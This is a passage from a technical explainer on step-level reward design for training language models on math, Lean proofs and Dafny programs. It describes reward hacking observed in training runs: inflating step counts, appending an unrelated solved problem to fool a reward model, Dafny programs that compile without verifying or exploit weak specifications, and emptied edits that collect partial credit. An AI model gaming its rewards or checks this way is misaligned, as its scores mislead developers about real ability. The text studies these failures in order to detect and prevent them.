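| Outcome only | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | No signal |
| Tactic scores on first tokens | +2.48 | −0.88 | −0.93 | −0.05 for correct starts, −0.10 for the rest |
| Reward for the correct start | +0.63 | +0.13 | −0.38 | +0.33 for correct starts, −0.17 for the rest |
| Step scores only in failed groups | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | Depends on the sums of later scores |
| Selective advantage | +1.73 | 0 | −0.58 | No signal |

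In every row, an idle step in the successful attempt gets the same value as a useful one. If the checker could also recognise idle steps, as exact solvers for some games can, the training signal could give them a third value.

### Why splitting steps can pay

If the reward for partial success is the share of steps that the checker accepts, a model can raise its score without reasoning any better. A solution with four steps and one error scores 0.75. If the model splits the three correct steps into 19 smaller ones and makes the same error, it scores 0.95. Adding 0 to both sides of an equation 16 times would raise the score just as much. An exact checker doesn't prevent this *step inflation*, because the extra steps are all correct.

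GRPO can turn a small difference of this kind into a strong signal. Rahman and colleagues tested a reward that weights the share of accepted steps at 0.4 and the verdict on the whole solution at 0.6. A failed solution with one error in four steps gets 0.30, and one with a single error in 20 steps gets 0.38. If a group contains three of the short solutions and one of the long ones, the standard deviation of the rewards is only about 0.035. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so the long solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and the short ones get −0.58. A real success among three failures would produce the same advantages.

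This reward did worst of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared. In one example, the model solved a problem in 19 steps early in training but took 39 later, spreading simple additions over several lines. Without a penalty for extra steps, selective advantage also inflated the number of steps, partly because the learned PRM missed more errors as solutions grew longer.

Liu and colleagues encountered step inflation too. When they rewarded everything before the first error, the model learned to split the step containing the error so that more text came before the mistake. They responded by withholding the reward from the last part of the correct text, over as many tokens as the problem statement contains, so that small steps added just before the error earn no reward. The number of steps fell substantially and accuracy improved, but they chose the length of the unrewarded part by experiment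 and don't expect it to suit every task.

Dividing by the number of steps can create the opposite problem. Rahman and colleagues also tested a reward in which each correct step of a K-step solution earns 1/K. Models responded by putting the whole solution into one step, which earns 1. With an exact checker, this would remove most of the benefit of checking steps, because a rejection would no longer show where the error was.

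The tactic scores for Lean are less exposed to step inflation. Every extra tactic in a failed proof adds another penalty, so padding it brings no benefit. An idle tactic in a successful proof earns credit, but Kim and Yun found that average proof length stayed stable during training. The time limit and a cap of 1,024 tokens per proof may have helped.

A learned PRM allows cruder tricks. Some of Rahman and colleagues' models added an unrelated problem they could already solve to their responses, and the PRM scored that problem instead. The training reward reached its maximum while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. Allowing only one final answer per response stopped this. Lean wouldn't have this weakness, because a proof has to establish the theorem the developer supplied.

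### Partial credit for programs that only compile

Rewards for intermediate stages can fail in a similar way even when they don't depend on a count of steps. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier tries to prove that a program's code meets its *specification*, a set of conditions on the program's inputs and outputs.

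A program received a reward of 1 if it compiled and the verifier accepted it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. It also received 0 if it changed the specification or switched off verification. The partial credit gave the model something to learn from at the start, when almost none of its programs passed verification. Like a Lean tactic that runs without error, a program that compiles is legal but may be no closer to a solution.

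A small partial credit can still produce a large advantage. Tan's model wrote eight programs for each task. If one compiles and the other seven don't, the one that compiles gets an advantage of about +2.65, the same as if it had passed verification. The difference between rewards of 0.1 and 1 only matters when both occur in the same group. If one program passes, one only compiles and six earn nothing, the advantages are about +2.63, −0.11 and −0.42.

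The first run used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 618 tasks. The average reward on 265 other tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. But when Tan read the programs the model wrote for five of these tasks during training, he found that they had become short and repetitive, and that some followed templates that compiled without passing verification.

Other programs passed because the specification was poor. In one task, the only condition on the result was that it must not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed. In another, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. The verifier correctly accepted both programs, since they satisfied the written conditions. Five tasks are too few to show how common each problem was.

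Tan next used a language model to rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 that seemed faithful to their descriptions, not too easy and free of obvious hints. In a new run on these tasks, the average test reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Better specifications made the reward more meaningful but much rarer, so more groups contained no successes to learn from.

A third run used a model with 30 billion parameters, which had up to four attempts per task and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. On test tasks, the share of attempts that compiled rose from about 5 to 67 per cent, but the share that passed verification reached only about 10 per cent. Within four attempts, the model solved 31.1 per cent of the tasks.

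Most of these successes came on the first attempt. In a sample of 320 test runs, the model repaired a failed program only three times. In the training logs, 52.5 per cent of the runs that began with a failure had later edits that shrank to nothing or almost nothing. The partial credit may have encouraged this, because some empty programs compile and earn 0.1, whereas a serious attempt with a typing error earns nothing.

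### What to log during training

A single reward curve would have hidden both kinds of exploitation. With step inflation, the number of steps grows and the share of accepted steps in failed responses rises, while the rate of final success stays flat. In the Dafny runs, the compilation rate rose far above the verification rate, and the outputs became shorter and, in the first run, more alike. A limit on length alone would catch only step inflation. A developer should therefore plot the success rate at each stage separately, along with the number of steps, the length of responses and their similarity from one checkpoint to the next.

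It also helps to log the share of groups in which no attempt succeeds. In these groups, partial rewards alone determine the update, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn a trivial difference in reward into an advantage as large as a success would get. If most groups have no successes, a rising reward is weak evidence that the model is learning to solve the task.

If the step scores come from a PRM, a second PRM not used in training can show whether the policy has learned to exploit the first. Agrawal and colleagues ran this check on problems that a model had failed repeatedly. After training on the product of one PRM's step scores, the responses scored 0.51 with that PRM but only 0.03 with another. With their own method, the scores were 0.20 and 0.14. Fewer than 2 per cent of answers were right in either case, so their method's higher score with the second PRM didn't come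 with more solved problems.

Tan counts a program as a *strict success* if it passes the verifier, leaves the specification unchanged, and avoids commands that bypass the proof. The *hack rate* is the share of passing programs that aren't strict successes. A program that always returns 0 still counts as a strict success if it passes because the specification is weak, since it neither changes the specification nor bypasses the proof. Tan found that program by reading the model's outputs, so a developer should also save and read a sample from every checkpoint.

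## Supplying a measure of progress

An exact checker accepts valid steps whether or not they make progress, so a reward based only on its verdicts can't favour the useful ones. To tell them apart, a system needs a second number from another source. The table lists the usual sources. In the formulas, s is the state before a step, s′ is the state after it, and V is the expected final reward.

| Source | Formula | Cost of scoring one step |
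|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | V̂(s′) = successes / n | n continuations, each running to the end of the solution |
| Learned value | V_θ(s′), a trained model's estimate of V(s′) | One call to the model, plus the earlier cost of training it |
| Change in value | V(s′) − V(s) | One new value, since the previous step already supplied V(s) |
| Predicted steps remaining | −n̂(s′), where n̂ is the prediction | One call to a model trained on finished proofs |
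| Open goals in a proof | 1 − g′/g, where g and g′ are the numbers of goals before and after | Almost nothing, since Lean lists the goals anyway |

### Sampling continuations, or learning to predict them

The most direct way to measure the value of a state is to let a policy continue from it n times and compute the fraction of attempts that succeed. This is a *Monte Carlo* estimate, an average over random samples. Math-Shepherd's soft labels are Monte Carlo estimates with n = 8.

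Small samples give noisy estimates. The standard error is √(V(1 − V)/n), which comes to 0.18 for eight continuations from a state with a value of 0.5. In the equation example, three of the four steps changed the value by less than 0.18. To measure a change of 0.05 with a standard error half that size, a developer needs about 800 continuations each from the state before the step and the state after it.

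The computation required also grows with the length of the solution. In a 20-step solution, the average continuation is about half as long as the solution, so generating eight continuations from each step produces about 80 times as much text as the solution.

For this reason, developers usually do the sampling once and train a model to predict the results. Setlur and colleagues first sample complete "seed" solutions, then sample several continuations from every point in each one. With a small sampling budget, they got better results from many seeds and few continuations, because the model trained on more kinds of step, but with a larger budget, sampling more continuations from each point to reduce noise worked better. They also used part of the budget to find the first step at which a promising attempt lost most of its value. The trained model can then score a step in one call, but its errors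 can build up over a long solution when a search relies on its scores.

### From value to change in value

A value measures how promising a state is, which is different from whether the last step helped. The difference matters in *beam search*, where a system keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, extends each of them by several possible steps, and keeps the best results. Setlur and colleagues give an example in which one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and another raises it by 0.20. With invented starting values, the two steps might look like this:

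| Partial solution | Value before the step | Value after the step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |

If the system has room for only one of them and ranks them by value, it keeps A, whose last step did harm, and discards B. Setlur and colleagues instead rank steps by an *effective reward*:

Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a)

Here Q^π(s, a) is the value after step a under π, the policy that the developer wants to improve. A^μ(s, a) is the change in value under a second policy μ, called the *prover*, and α is the weight on that change. A *process advantage verifier* (PAV) is a model trained to predict A^μ. Suppose for simplicity that both policies have the values in the table. With α = 0.5, A scores 0.525 and B scores 0.60, so the system keeps B. Any α above 0.2 gives the same result.

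B is still slightly less likely to succeed than A, so keeping it is risky. The argument for keeping it is that a beam ranked by value alone can fill with continuations of a few strong openings. In Setlur and colleagues' tests, beams ranked by the effective reward contained a right answer more often than beams ranked by value.

### Why the prover should be a different policy

It would be simplest to let the policy in training serve as its own prover. But its advantage is A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), so the effective reward becomes

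(1 + α) Q^π(s, a) − α V^π(s)

The last term is the same for every step the policy could take from s. Such terms average to zero in a policy-gradient update, which raises the probability of each step in proportion to its reward, so only the ordinary outcome update remains, multiplied by 1 + α. Good estimates of the policy's own advantages can still make the update less noisy, but they don't change its average direction. Setlur and colleagues include in this category a method by Kazemnejad and colleagues that samples these advantages during training.

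A very weak prover fails whatever step the policy takes, so its value and every advantage stay near 0. A very strong prover's value stays close to 1, whether the policy takes a useful step or merely restates the question. Rewarding the strong prover's value instead of the change in it was even worse. The policies learned to just rephrase the question, because the strong prover could still solve it and the value stayed high.

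A convenient way to get a prover of intermediate strength is to let the policy write K solutions and keep the best one. If the selection is perfect, this *best-of-K* prover fails only when all K solutions fail, so a state with value V under the policy has the value

V_K = 1 − (1 − V)^K

Suppose the policy succeeds 20 per cent of the time from some state. A useful step raises this to 30 per cent, a harmful one lowers it to 10 per cent, and the policy is equally likely to take either. The table shows how the same two steps look to three provers:

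| Prover | Value before | Change after the useful step | Change after the harmful step | Variance of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself (K = 1) | 0.20 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.010 |
| Best of 4 | 0.59 | +0.17 | −0.25 | 0.043 |
| Best of 32 | 0.999 | +0.001 | −0.03 | 0.0003 |

With K = 4 the variance is about four times as large as under the policy itself, and with K = 32 it almost disappears. Setlur and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, the guaranteed improvement from one update grows with the variance of the prover's advantages over the steps that the policy proposes. The guaranteed improvement shrinks if the prover and the policy rank those steps in opposite ways. A good prover therefore has to separate the policy's steps clearly without disagreeing too much with the policy about which ones are better. It can do this even if it is weaker than the policy.

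They first tested this on a toy task in which a small network had to write a sequence of ten tokens containing a hidden pattern. The reward was 1 if the whole pattern appeared and 0 otherwise. Training on the outcome alone was ineffective, while training on the effective reward with a suitable prover reached 100 per cent accuracy in 350 updates. A single number set the prover's strength. The network itself started at about 5 on this scale, and only provers between 8 and 15 helped. The experiment used almost exact values, so it shows what a good progress signal can do but not how easy it is to obtain one.

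### What process advantage verifiers gained

The main experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH, a set of competition problems. Setlur and colleagues compared beam search using PAVs with using an outcome reward model to choose the best of many finished solutions. Beam search with PAVs was more than 8 per cent more accurate for the same amount of compute. According to the paper's summary, it also needed 1.5 to 5 times less compute to reach the same accuracy, while the detailed results give a factor of 10 for the two smaller models and 5 for the largest.

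The choice of prover had the predicted effect. For the 2-billion-parameter model, best-of-4 worked better as a prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the 27-billion-parameter model itself.

In reinforcement learning, adding PAV rewards to outcome rewards raised accuracy by more than 7 per cent for both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, and training reached a given accuracy about six times faster. The summary gives lower figures of more than 6 per cent and five to six times. The smallest model was the best prover for both, even though the policies became stronger than it within a few updates. The trained policies also solved some problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. One likely reason is that a useful step in a failed attempt can still earn a positive reward, so the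 policy keeps producing it.

These gains are substantial, but they come from models that are now old and from a single family of problems. Setlur and colleagues kept each prover fixed during training and left open how to choose a new one as the policy improves.

By design, PAVs don't check correctness. Setlur and colleagues argue that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach a right answer. A PAV can therefore reward a false step if that step makes the prover more likely to succeed, for example when it combines a useful idea with a small error that the prover usually corrects. Developers still need the checker for proofs and other tasks in which people rely on the steps.

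### Linking the step scores to the outcome

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, introduced a method called Conditional Reward Modeling, or CRM, which scores a step by the risk that it spoils the solution. A model predicts h(t), the probability that step t leads to a state from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer, given that no earlier step has done so. The probability that the solution is still intact after t steps is then

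S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

and the reward for step t is

r_t = log(1 − h(t)) = log S(t) − log S(t − 1)

If three steps have risks of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.10, S(t) falls from 1 to 0.95, then to 0.76 and 0.684. With natural logarithms, the rewards are −0.05, −0.22 and −0.11, which add up to log 0.684 = −0.38. The step rewards always add up to the logarithm of the score for the whole solution, so the two can't conflict. The scores also have the same meaning for every problem, so partial solutions with different beginnings can be compared.

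Under CRM no reward can be positive, so a model can't raise its total by adding steps. Older reward models trained on the same data allowed this. When Zhang and colleagues used them without an answer key, the reward climbed while accuracy fell, and the responses became long and almost entirely repetitive, whereas CRM training stayed stable. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 77.8 per cent with CRM, 71.6 per cent with an ordinary PRM and 76.0 per cent with PURE, the best of the other methods. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 43.3 per cent with CRM and 26.6 per cent with PURE, a difference of only five problems out of 30. Combining CRM with rewards for correct answers raised the MATH500 score to 80.4 per cent but lowered the AIME score to 33.3 per cent, which suggests that the AIME figures are noisy.

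CRM measures risk, not distance to the solution. Correct steps have a low h(t) whether they are useful or idle, so both kinds receive almost no reward. S(t) is highest before the model writes anything and never rises afterwards. CRM therefore removes the incentive to add idle steps, but doesn't favour useful steps over them. If an exact checker of legality supplied h(t), every accepted step would receive a reward of 0 and every rejected step a reward of minus infinity.

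An exact checker could be more useful for training a model like CRM. In part of the training data, the first wrong step in each failed solution is marked. Without these marks, CRM chose a right answer from 128 candidates for 38.2 per cent of problems. This rose to 47.6 per cent with a tenth of the marks and 56.6 per cent with all of them. Where an exact checker can read the steps, it could mark the first illegal one with little effort, although it would miss legal steps that lead to a dead end.

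More recent methods are designed to work without a separate scoring model. In *Step Potential Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) probe the policy at each step and compute a score that combines its confidence in an answer with whether that answer is right. Their training rule increases the reward for steps that raise this score and penalises steps that lower it. It also penalises idle steps at the end of a solution, after the score has levelled off. Wu and colleagues report higher accuracy with much shorter responses.

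### Estimating the distance to the end of a Lean proof

In Lean, a natural measure of progress is the number of tactics still needed. George, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LeanProgress*, trained a model to predict this number. They searched for proofs with ReProver, a model that proposes Lean tactics, and kept the shortest one found for each theorem. If a proof has n states, the state at position l gets the label n − l. Most of the proofs were one or two steps long, so the team kept 1 per cent of the data from proofs of up to five steps and all of it from proofs of 21 or more. This raised the average proof length from 2.5 to 10.1.

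The finished model has 1.3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. It predicts the exact number of remaining steps 75.8 per cent of the time when given the earlier tactics as well as the current state, and 62.5 per cent when given only the state. Its average error is 3.15 steps. Since about three quarters of the predictions are right, the wrong ones must be off by about 13 steps on average.

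George and colleagues then used the predictions to choose which state a search should expand next. The score of a state is

C = α N + (1 − α) P, with N = −2n̂ / N_max

where P is the log probability that the tactic generator gives to the tactics so far, n̂ is the predicted number of remaining steps and N_max is the largest possible number. Suppose that N_max is 20 and α is 0.2. A state with two predicted steps left and P = −1.3 scores −1.08. A state with eight steps left and P = −1.2 scores −1.12. The search expands the first state, although the generator slightly preferred the second.

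The weight on the prediction made a large difference to the share of theorems proved within two minutes each:

| Weight α on predicted steps | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| 0 (log probability only) | 41.4% |
| 0.2 | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% |
| 1 (predicted steps only) | 18.5% |

The predictor helps when added to the generator's own rankings but works poorly alone. This is probably because all its training states came from successful proofs. It was trained to estimate how long a proof takes when one exists, but never on dead ends, so it may assign a short distance to a goal that has no proof.

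AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, estimates a similar distance on a much larger scale. With help from a separate geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. Every tactic earns a reward of −1, so a proof that needs six more tactics in a row has a return of −6. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the Lean state, proposes tactics and predicts this return, which gives an estimate of the remaining distance to a finished proof. Lean checks each tactic by running it, and the system discards any that fail.

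When a tactic splits a goal into independent subgoals, the system uses the return of the hardest subgoal, not the sum of the returns. The value of a state is thus minus the number of tactics in the longest remaining branch. Suppose one tactic leaves two subgoals that need four tactics each, and another leaves two that need one and six. The first split has a value of −4 and the second −6, although the second needs only seven tactics in total and the first needs eight. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages the system to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

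The search converts a predicted distance into a score between 0 and 1:

Q(s, a) = γ^(−V(s, a) − 1)

In their supplementary information, Hubert and colleagues report a discount γ of 0.99. A tactic with V = −1 scores 1, one with V = −11 scores about 0.90, and one with V = −101 scores about 0.37. An untried tactic starts with a value 32 below the network's prediction for the current state, as if it led 32 tactics further from the end of the proof. When several subgoals are open, the search instead favours the one that looks hardest, because the proof needs all of them.

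The network learns only from attempts that ended in a proof or a disproof, so, like LeanProgress, it isn't trained directly on failed attempts. AlphaProof partly makes up for this by trying to disprove statements in half of its training attempts. The main training run took about 80,000 days of computing on a TPU, one of Google's AI chips, and translating problems into Lean took about 100,000 more. AlphaProof solved three of the five olympiad problems it attempted, but the whole system produced this result, so it doesn't show how much the distance estimate contributed.

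Newer Lean systems divide the work in a similar way, often using a general language model to estimate progress. In *VERITAS* (2026), Lean confirms the part of a proof before the first error, and a language model then scores the resulting state from 0 to 1. *Reap* (2026) trains a small prover with a penalty of one unit per tactic and compares its proofs of one theorem from two stages of training. The earlier proof repeatedly simplified and repaired the same expressions, while the later one was much more direct. The penalty discourages idle steps that Lean would accept, but one theorem is only an illustration.

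A language model's estimates can be cheap. In *LEVER* (2026), a model sorts each open goal into one of seven bins by the expected cost or length of its proof, and these calls account for only 0.89 per cent of the system's spending. The paper also describes a failed estimate of *impurity*, the number of results a proof cites from outside its own subject. The system initially assigned every unproved goal an impurity of 0, the lowest possible value. This made every open goal look better than any finished work, so the search kept starting again and its graph of goals grew huge. Replacing the estimate with a constant of 4 solved the problem.

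### Why open goals are a poor count

Lean reports the number of open goals after every tactic, so a developer might simply reward a fall in that number. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, tried this with the formula

max(0, 1 − g′/g)

where g is the number of goals before a tactic and g′ the number after it. They added this reward, and two others, to a plain reward for success or failure, and tested the results on MiniF2F with 32 attempts per problem:

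| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 63.1% |
| Success or failure only | 68.4% |
| With the goal-count reward | 67.2% |
| With a reward for powerful automatic tactics | 68.0% |
| With a tactic-count reward | 69.2% |

The goal-count reward did worse than a plain success-or-failure reward by about three problems out of 244. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. The test was also narrow because only successful proofs received the extra reward, so it couldn't help the model learn from failed attempts, where a progress signal should matter most. The small gain from counting tactics is hard to interpret. Ji and colleagues write that fewer tactics often mean a better proof, but the formula they print adds the number of tactics to the reward, which would favour longer proofs.

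The proof of "p and q" from the beginning of this topic illustrates one problem with counting goals. The table compares the goal-count reward with AlphaProof's value:

| Tactic | Open goals | Goal-count reward | Longest branch left | AlphaProof's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `apply And.intro` | 1 → 2 | 0 | 2 → 1 | −2 → −1 |
| `exact hp` | 2 → 1 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | −1 → −1 |
| `exact hq` | 1 → 0 | 1 | 1 → 0 | −1 → 0 |

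Splitting the conjunction makes the proof possible, but it raises the number of goals from 1 to 2 and scores 0, the same as an idle step. Without the "max", it would score −1. AlphaProof's value improves at this step because each of the two new goals is closer to completion than the original. The value doesn't improve when `exact hp` closes the first goal, since the other branch is still just as long, so a distance based on the longest branch also misses some progress.

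Counts can also fall when a proof gets worse. In the earlier example, supplying 5 for x lowered the count but left the false goal 5 − 2 = 0.

*IneqAgent* (2026), a system for proving inequalities in Lean, combines counts with a language model's judgment. Its rule for progress accepts any change to the text that leaves a proof compiling but unfinished, even if the change improves nothing. The language model also scores each step from 0 to 1 after seeing Lean's result. It is instructed not to reward longer text, cosmetic edits or the removal of a `sorry` without a valid proof.

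### Adding progress to the reward without changing the goal

Even a good measure of progress can do harm if a developer adds it to the reward carelessly. Suppose a model earns 0.1 for every step that raises the value and loses nothing for steps that lower it. It can then earn 0.1 repeatedly by adding 7 to both sides of an equation and subtracting it again. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses for steps can favour longer attempts or make a model put off finishing.

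Ng, Harada and Russell published a remedy in 1999, called *potential-based shaping*. The developer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number that estimates how good each state is, and adds this to the reward for a step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount applied to later rewards. With γ = 1, the extra reward is simply the change in potential. Over a whole attempt with states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the additions form a telescoping sum, in which each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

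(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of every final state is 0, the total is −Φ(s₀). *TACO* (2026) explains that this constant doesn't depend on the policy, so whatever policy was best before is still best. A loop that returns to the same state earns nothing, a property that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls "loop immunity".

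The next table uses the values from the equation example as potentials, starting from 0.80 for 3x + 5 = 20. The last column includes the outcome reward of 1 for a right answer.

| Attempt | Rewards, step by step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 5, then finish correctly | +0.15, +0.05 | 0.20 |
| Add 7, subtract 7, subtract 5, then finish correctly | −0.10, +0.10, +0.15, +0.05 | 0.20 |
| Write 3x = 25, then finish with a wrong answer | −0.75, −0.05 | −0.80 |

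The detour has no net effect, and a right answer is still worth exactly 1 more than a wrong one. But the model now receives a large penalty when it makes its mistake, not only at the end.

The potential of final states has to be 0 for this to work. Otherwise, a model could earn a reward by stopping in a state that looks promising. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee holds however inaccurate the potential is, although a bad one can misdirect the model while it learns.

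The same paper states that the potential may change during training, whereas *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends keeping it fixed because the standard guarantee does not directly apply to a changing potential. The two positions are compatible. The sum telescopes only if the number the system subtracts when it leaves a state equals the number it added when it arrived there. A developer who updates the potential can meet this condition by using one version throughout each attempt.

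Shaping doesn't penalise idle steps when γ = 1, since they leave the potential unchanged and earn 0. A discount makes their reward slightly negative. If Φ stays at 0.8 and γ is 0.98, an idle step earns 0.98 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.016. *SHAPE* (2026) builds on this effect, using a length-dependent discount to discourage long passages that make little progress.

### Where the guarantee stops

A language model's trace never returns to an earlier state, because every step makes it longer. After `revert` and `intro`, Lean's goals are back where they started, but a learned value computed from the whole trace may have changed. The rewards still telescope, so padding can't accumulate them without limit, but the loop is sure to earn exactly 0 only if the potential is computed from the goals themselves.

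GRPO also limits shaping because it normally gives a whole response a single advantage. If the final potential is 0, shaping adds the same constant to every response to a problem, and subtracting the group's mean removes it, so shaping has no effect. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) keeps a nonzero potential for the final response. The intermediate terms still cancel, which leaves a bonus for the quality of the finished response but no information about individual steps. To benefit from shaping, a developer has to give different steps different advantages.

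Kim and Yun describe their tactic scores for Lean as a form of potential-based shaping but don't claim the guarantee applies. One can write any list of rewards as differences in potential by taking Φ to be the running total of the rewards so far. That total isn't generally 0 at the end of a proof, so the policy can gain from changing it. Their analysis also assumes that the ideal value rises along a proof until the first error and then drops to 0. Real proofs don't always follow this pattern, because idle tactics don't raise the value and the legal but fatal use of `generalize` lowers it.

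Process advantage verifiers let the prover change what the policy learns, but this takes them outside the standard guarantee. Suppose an update credited each step with its own prover advantage plus the advantages of all later steps. The sum would telescope to the final reward minus the prover's value before the step. That value is the same for every step the policy could take next, so on average the update would match training on outcomes alone, whichever prover was used. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only with its own advantage, so the choice of prover matters. Without the guarantee, a badly chosen prover can mislead the policy as well as slow it down.

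## Training on both signals together

A developer with an exact checker and a measure of progress still has to combine them into one reward for each step. The simplest options are to add the two numbers, multiply them, or use the checker as a *gate*, so that only accepted steps receive credit for progress.

Let c be 1 for an accepted step and 0 for a rejected one, and let A be the change in value. The table applies each rule to the steps for solving 3x + 5 = 20, plus a promising but wrong step in which the model writes 3x + 5 − 5 = 20, without subtracting 5 on the right. The checker rejects this step, but suppose the policy usually corrects the omission, so its chance of success rises from 0.80 to 0.90.

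| Step | c | A | Add: c + A | Multiply: c × A | Gate: A if accepted, −1 if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 5 | 1 | +0.15 | 1.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Add 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 7 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Write 3x + 5 − 5 = 20 | 0 | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | −1 |
| Write 3x = 25 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0 | −1 |

Adding the two signals gives an idle step nearly as much reward as a useful one, and ten idle steps earn 10. The promising error earns little, but if the developer multiplied A by more than 10 before adding it, the error would earn more than the idle step. Multiplying the two signals gives the idle step nothing, but it also gives every wrong step 0, which is more than the −0.10 for the correct detour of adding 7 to both sides. Training would therefore favour a mistake over that detour.

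The gate avoids both problems because a change in value can't be lower than −1. However, it gives a promising error the same score as a hopeless one, which is reasonable for a proof but less clearly right when only the answer matters.

### What happens when the rewards are simply added

Adding a reward for correct steps to an outcome reward can ruin training. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) combined the two rewards, using a PRM to score the steps of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. The model scored 24.9 per cent on MATH before training and 30.6 per cent after training with a reward for right answers alone. With the PRM's score added at every step, it scored 11.2 per cent after one pass through the data. It had learned to write many short steps such as "Understand pattern", which the PRM scored at 0.98, and later steps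 of a single word or an emoji.

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. One subtracts a threshold from each step score and replaces any positive result with 0. The other rewards each step with the difference between neighbouring scores, so that the sum telescopes as in potential-based shaping. Using both raised accuracy to 31.4 per cent, slightly above the accuracy from training on right answers alone. With an exact checker and a threshold of 1, the first remedy gives −1 to rejected steps and 0 to all accepted steps, whether they are useful or padding.

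Another remedy is to replace the sum with a minimum. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PURE, which CRM outperformed in the comparison described earlier. PURE credits each step with the lowest score among that step and all later ones, and gives no credit to steps after the worst one. An idle step can't raise the minimum, and a wrong step lowers it however promising it is. Training on sums collapsed almost immediately, while training on minimums matched the results of outcome rewards in about 30 per cent of the training steps. But with an exact checker, an unfinished trace with one correct step would get a perfect score, so the developer still needs an outcome reward. Cheng and colleagues got their best model by adding a small share of outcome rewards.

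Reducing the weight on the easier reward is less reliable than making that reward conditional on the harder one. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for right answers and for keeping responses under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit. When they gave the length reward only for right answers, accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent with GRPO, and from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent with their own method. Legal steps are usually easier to produce than useful ones, so by the same logic a developer shouldn't reward legality on its own.

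As the Dafny example showed, GRPO can give a response the same advantage whether its reward is small or large. A response that is both correct and useful may then get no larger an advantage than one that is only correct. Liu, Dong and their co-authors normalise the rewards separately before adding them, which preserves the difference.

A developer can also lower the weight on step rewards during training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trains a video-editing agent with a judge that scores each turn. With a fixed weight, the step reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence without committing to a result, and 44.1 per cent of its attempts were cut off, compared with 0.3 per cent under outcome rewards alone. Lowering the weight over time removed most of this damage. The average score on three types of task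 was then 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 under outcome rewards alone. On the fourth type, the improvement over the untrained model was 0.141 instead of 0.050.

Adding a progress reward to a correctness reward is safer if the progress reward can't build up. *COBALT* (2026), which trains models to write code over several attempts, adds 0.1 times the increase in the share of tests passed over the best earlier attempt. A model that breaks a working program and then repairs it therefore earns nothing for the repair.

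### Where to put the gate

Some reward designs gate on the final answer instead of on each step. In *H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026), a wrong answer scores 0, and a right one scores 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for the quality of the reasoning as rated by a language model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 45.7 per cent of the test problems, compared with 39.1 per cent when the two scores were added. This evidence is thin, because the difference is about three problems out of 46. Without the gate, 34.2 per cent of wrong responses received high scores for their reasoning. *StructReward* (2026) gets the same effect by multiplying the step reward by 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, also advises gating on correctness once a model starts to exploit a reward with several parts.

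Giving step rewards only when the final answer is right removes them from every failed attempt, so a group of attempts with no right answer provides no training signal. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) describes a method that splits each problem into subproblems with checkable answers and gives credit only for the unbroken run of right answers at the start. A response that gets the first, second and fourth subproblems right but the third wrong earns credit for two. This lets failed attempts earn partial credit without rewarding work that follows an error.

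Partial credit brings back the incentive to pad the correct start of a solution. *Cliff* (2026) derives how small the credit must be to remove this incentive. The limit is so close to zero that the paper's main experiments give no partial credit.

### Scoring moves with a puzzle solver

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, put both signals on one scale. Their method, VPR, uses a program that can solve the task, called an *oracle*, to score each action:

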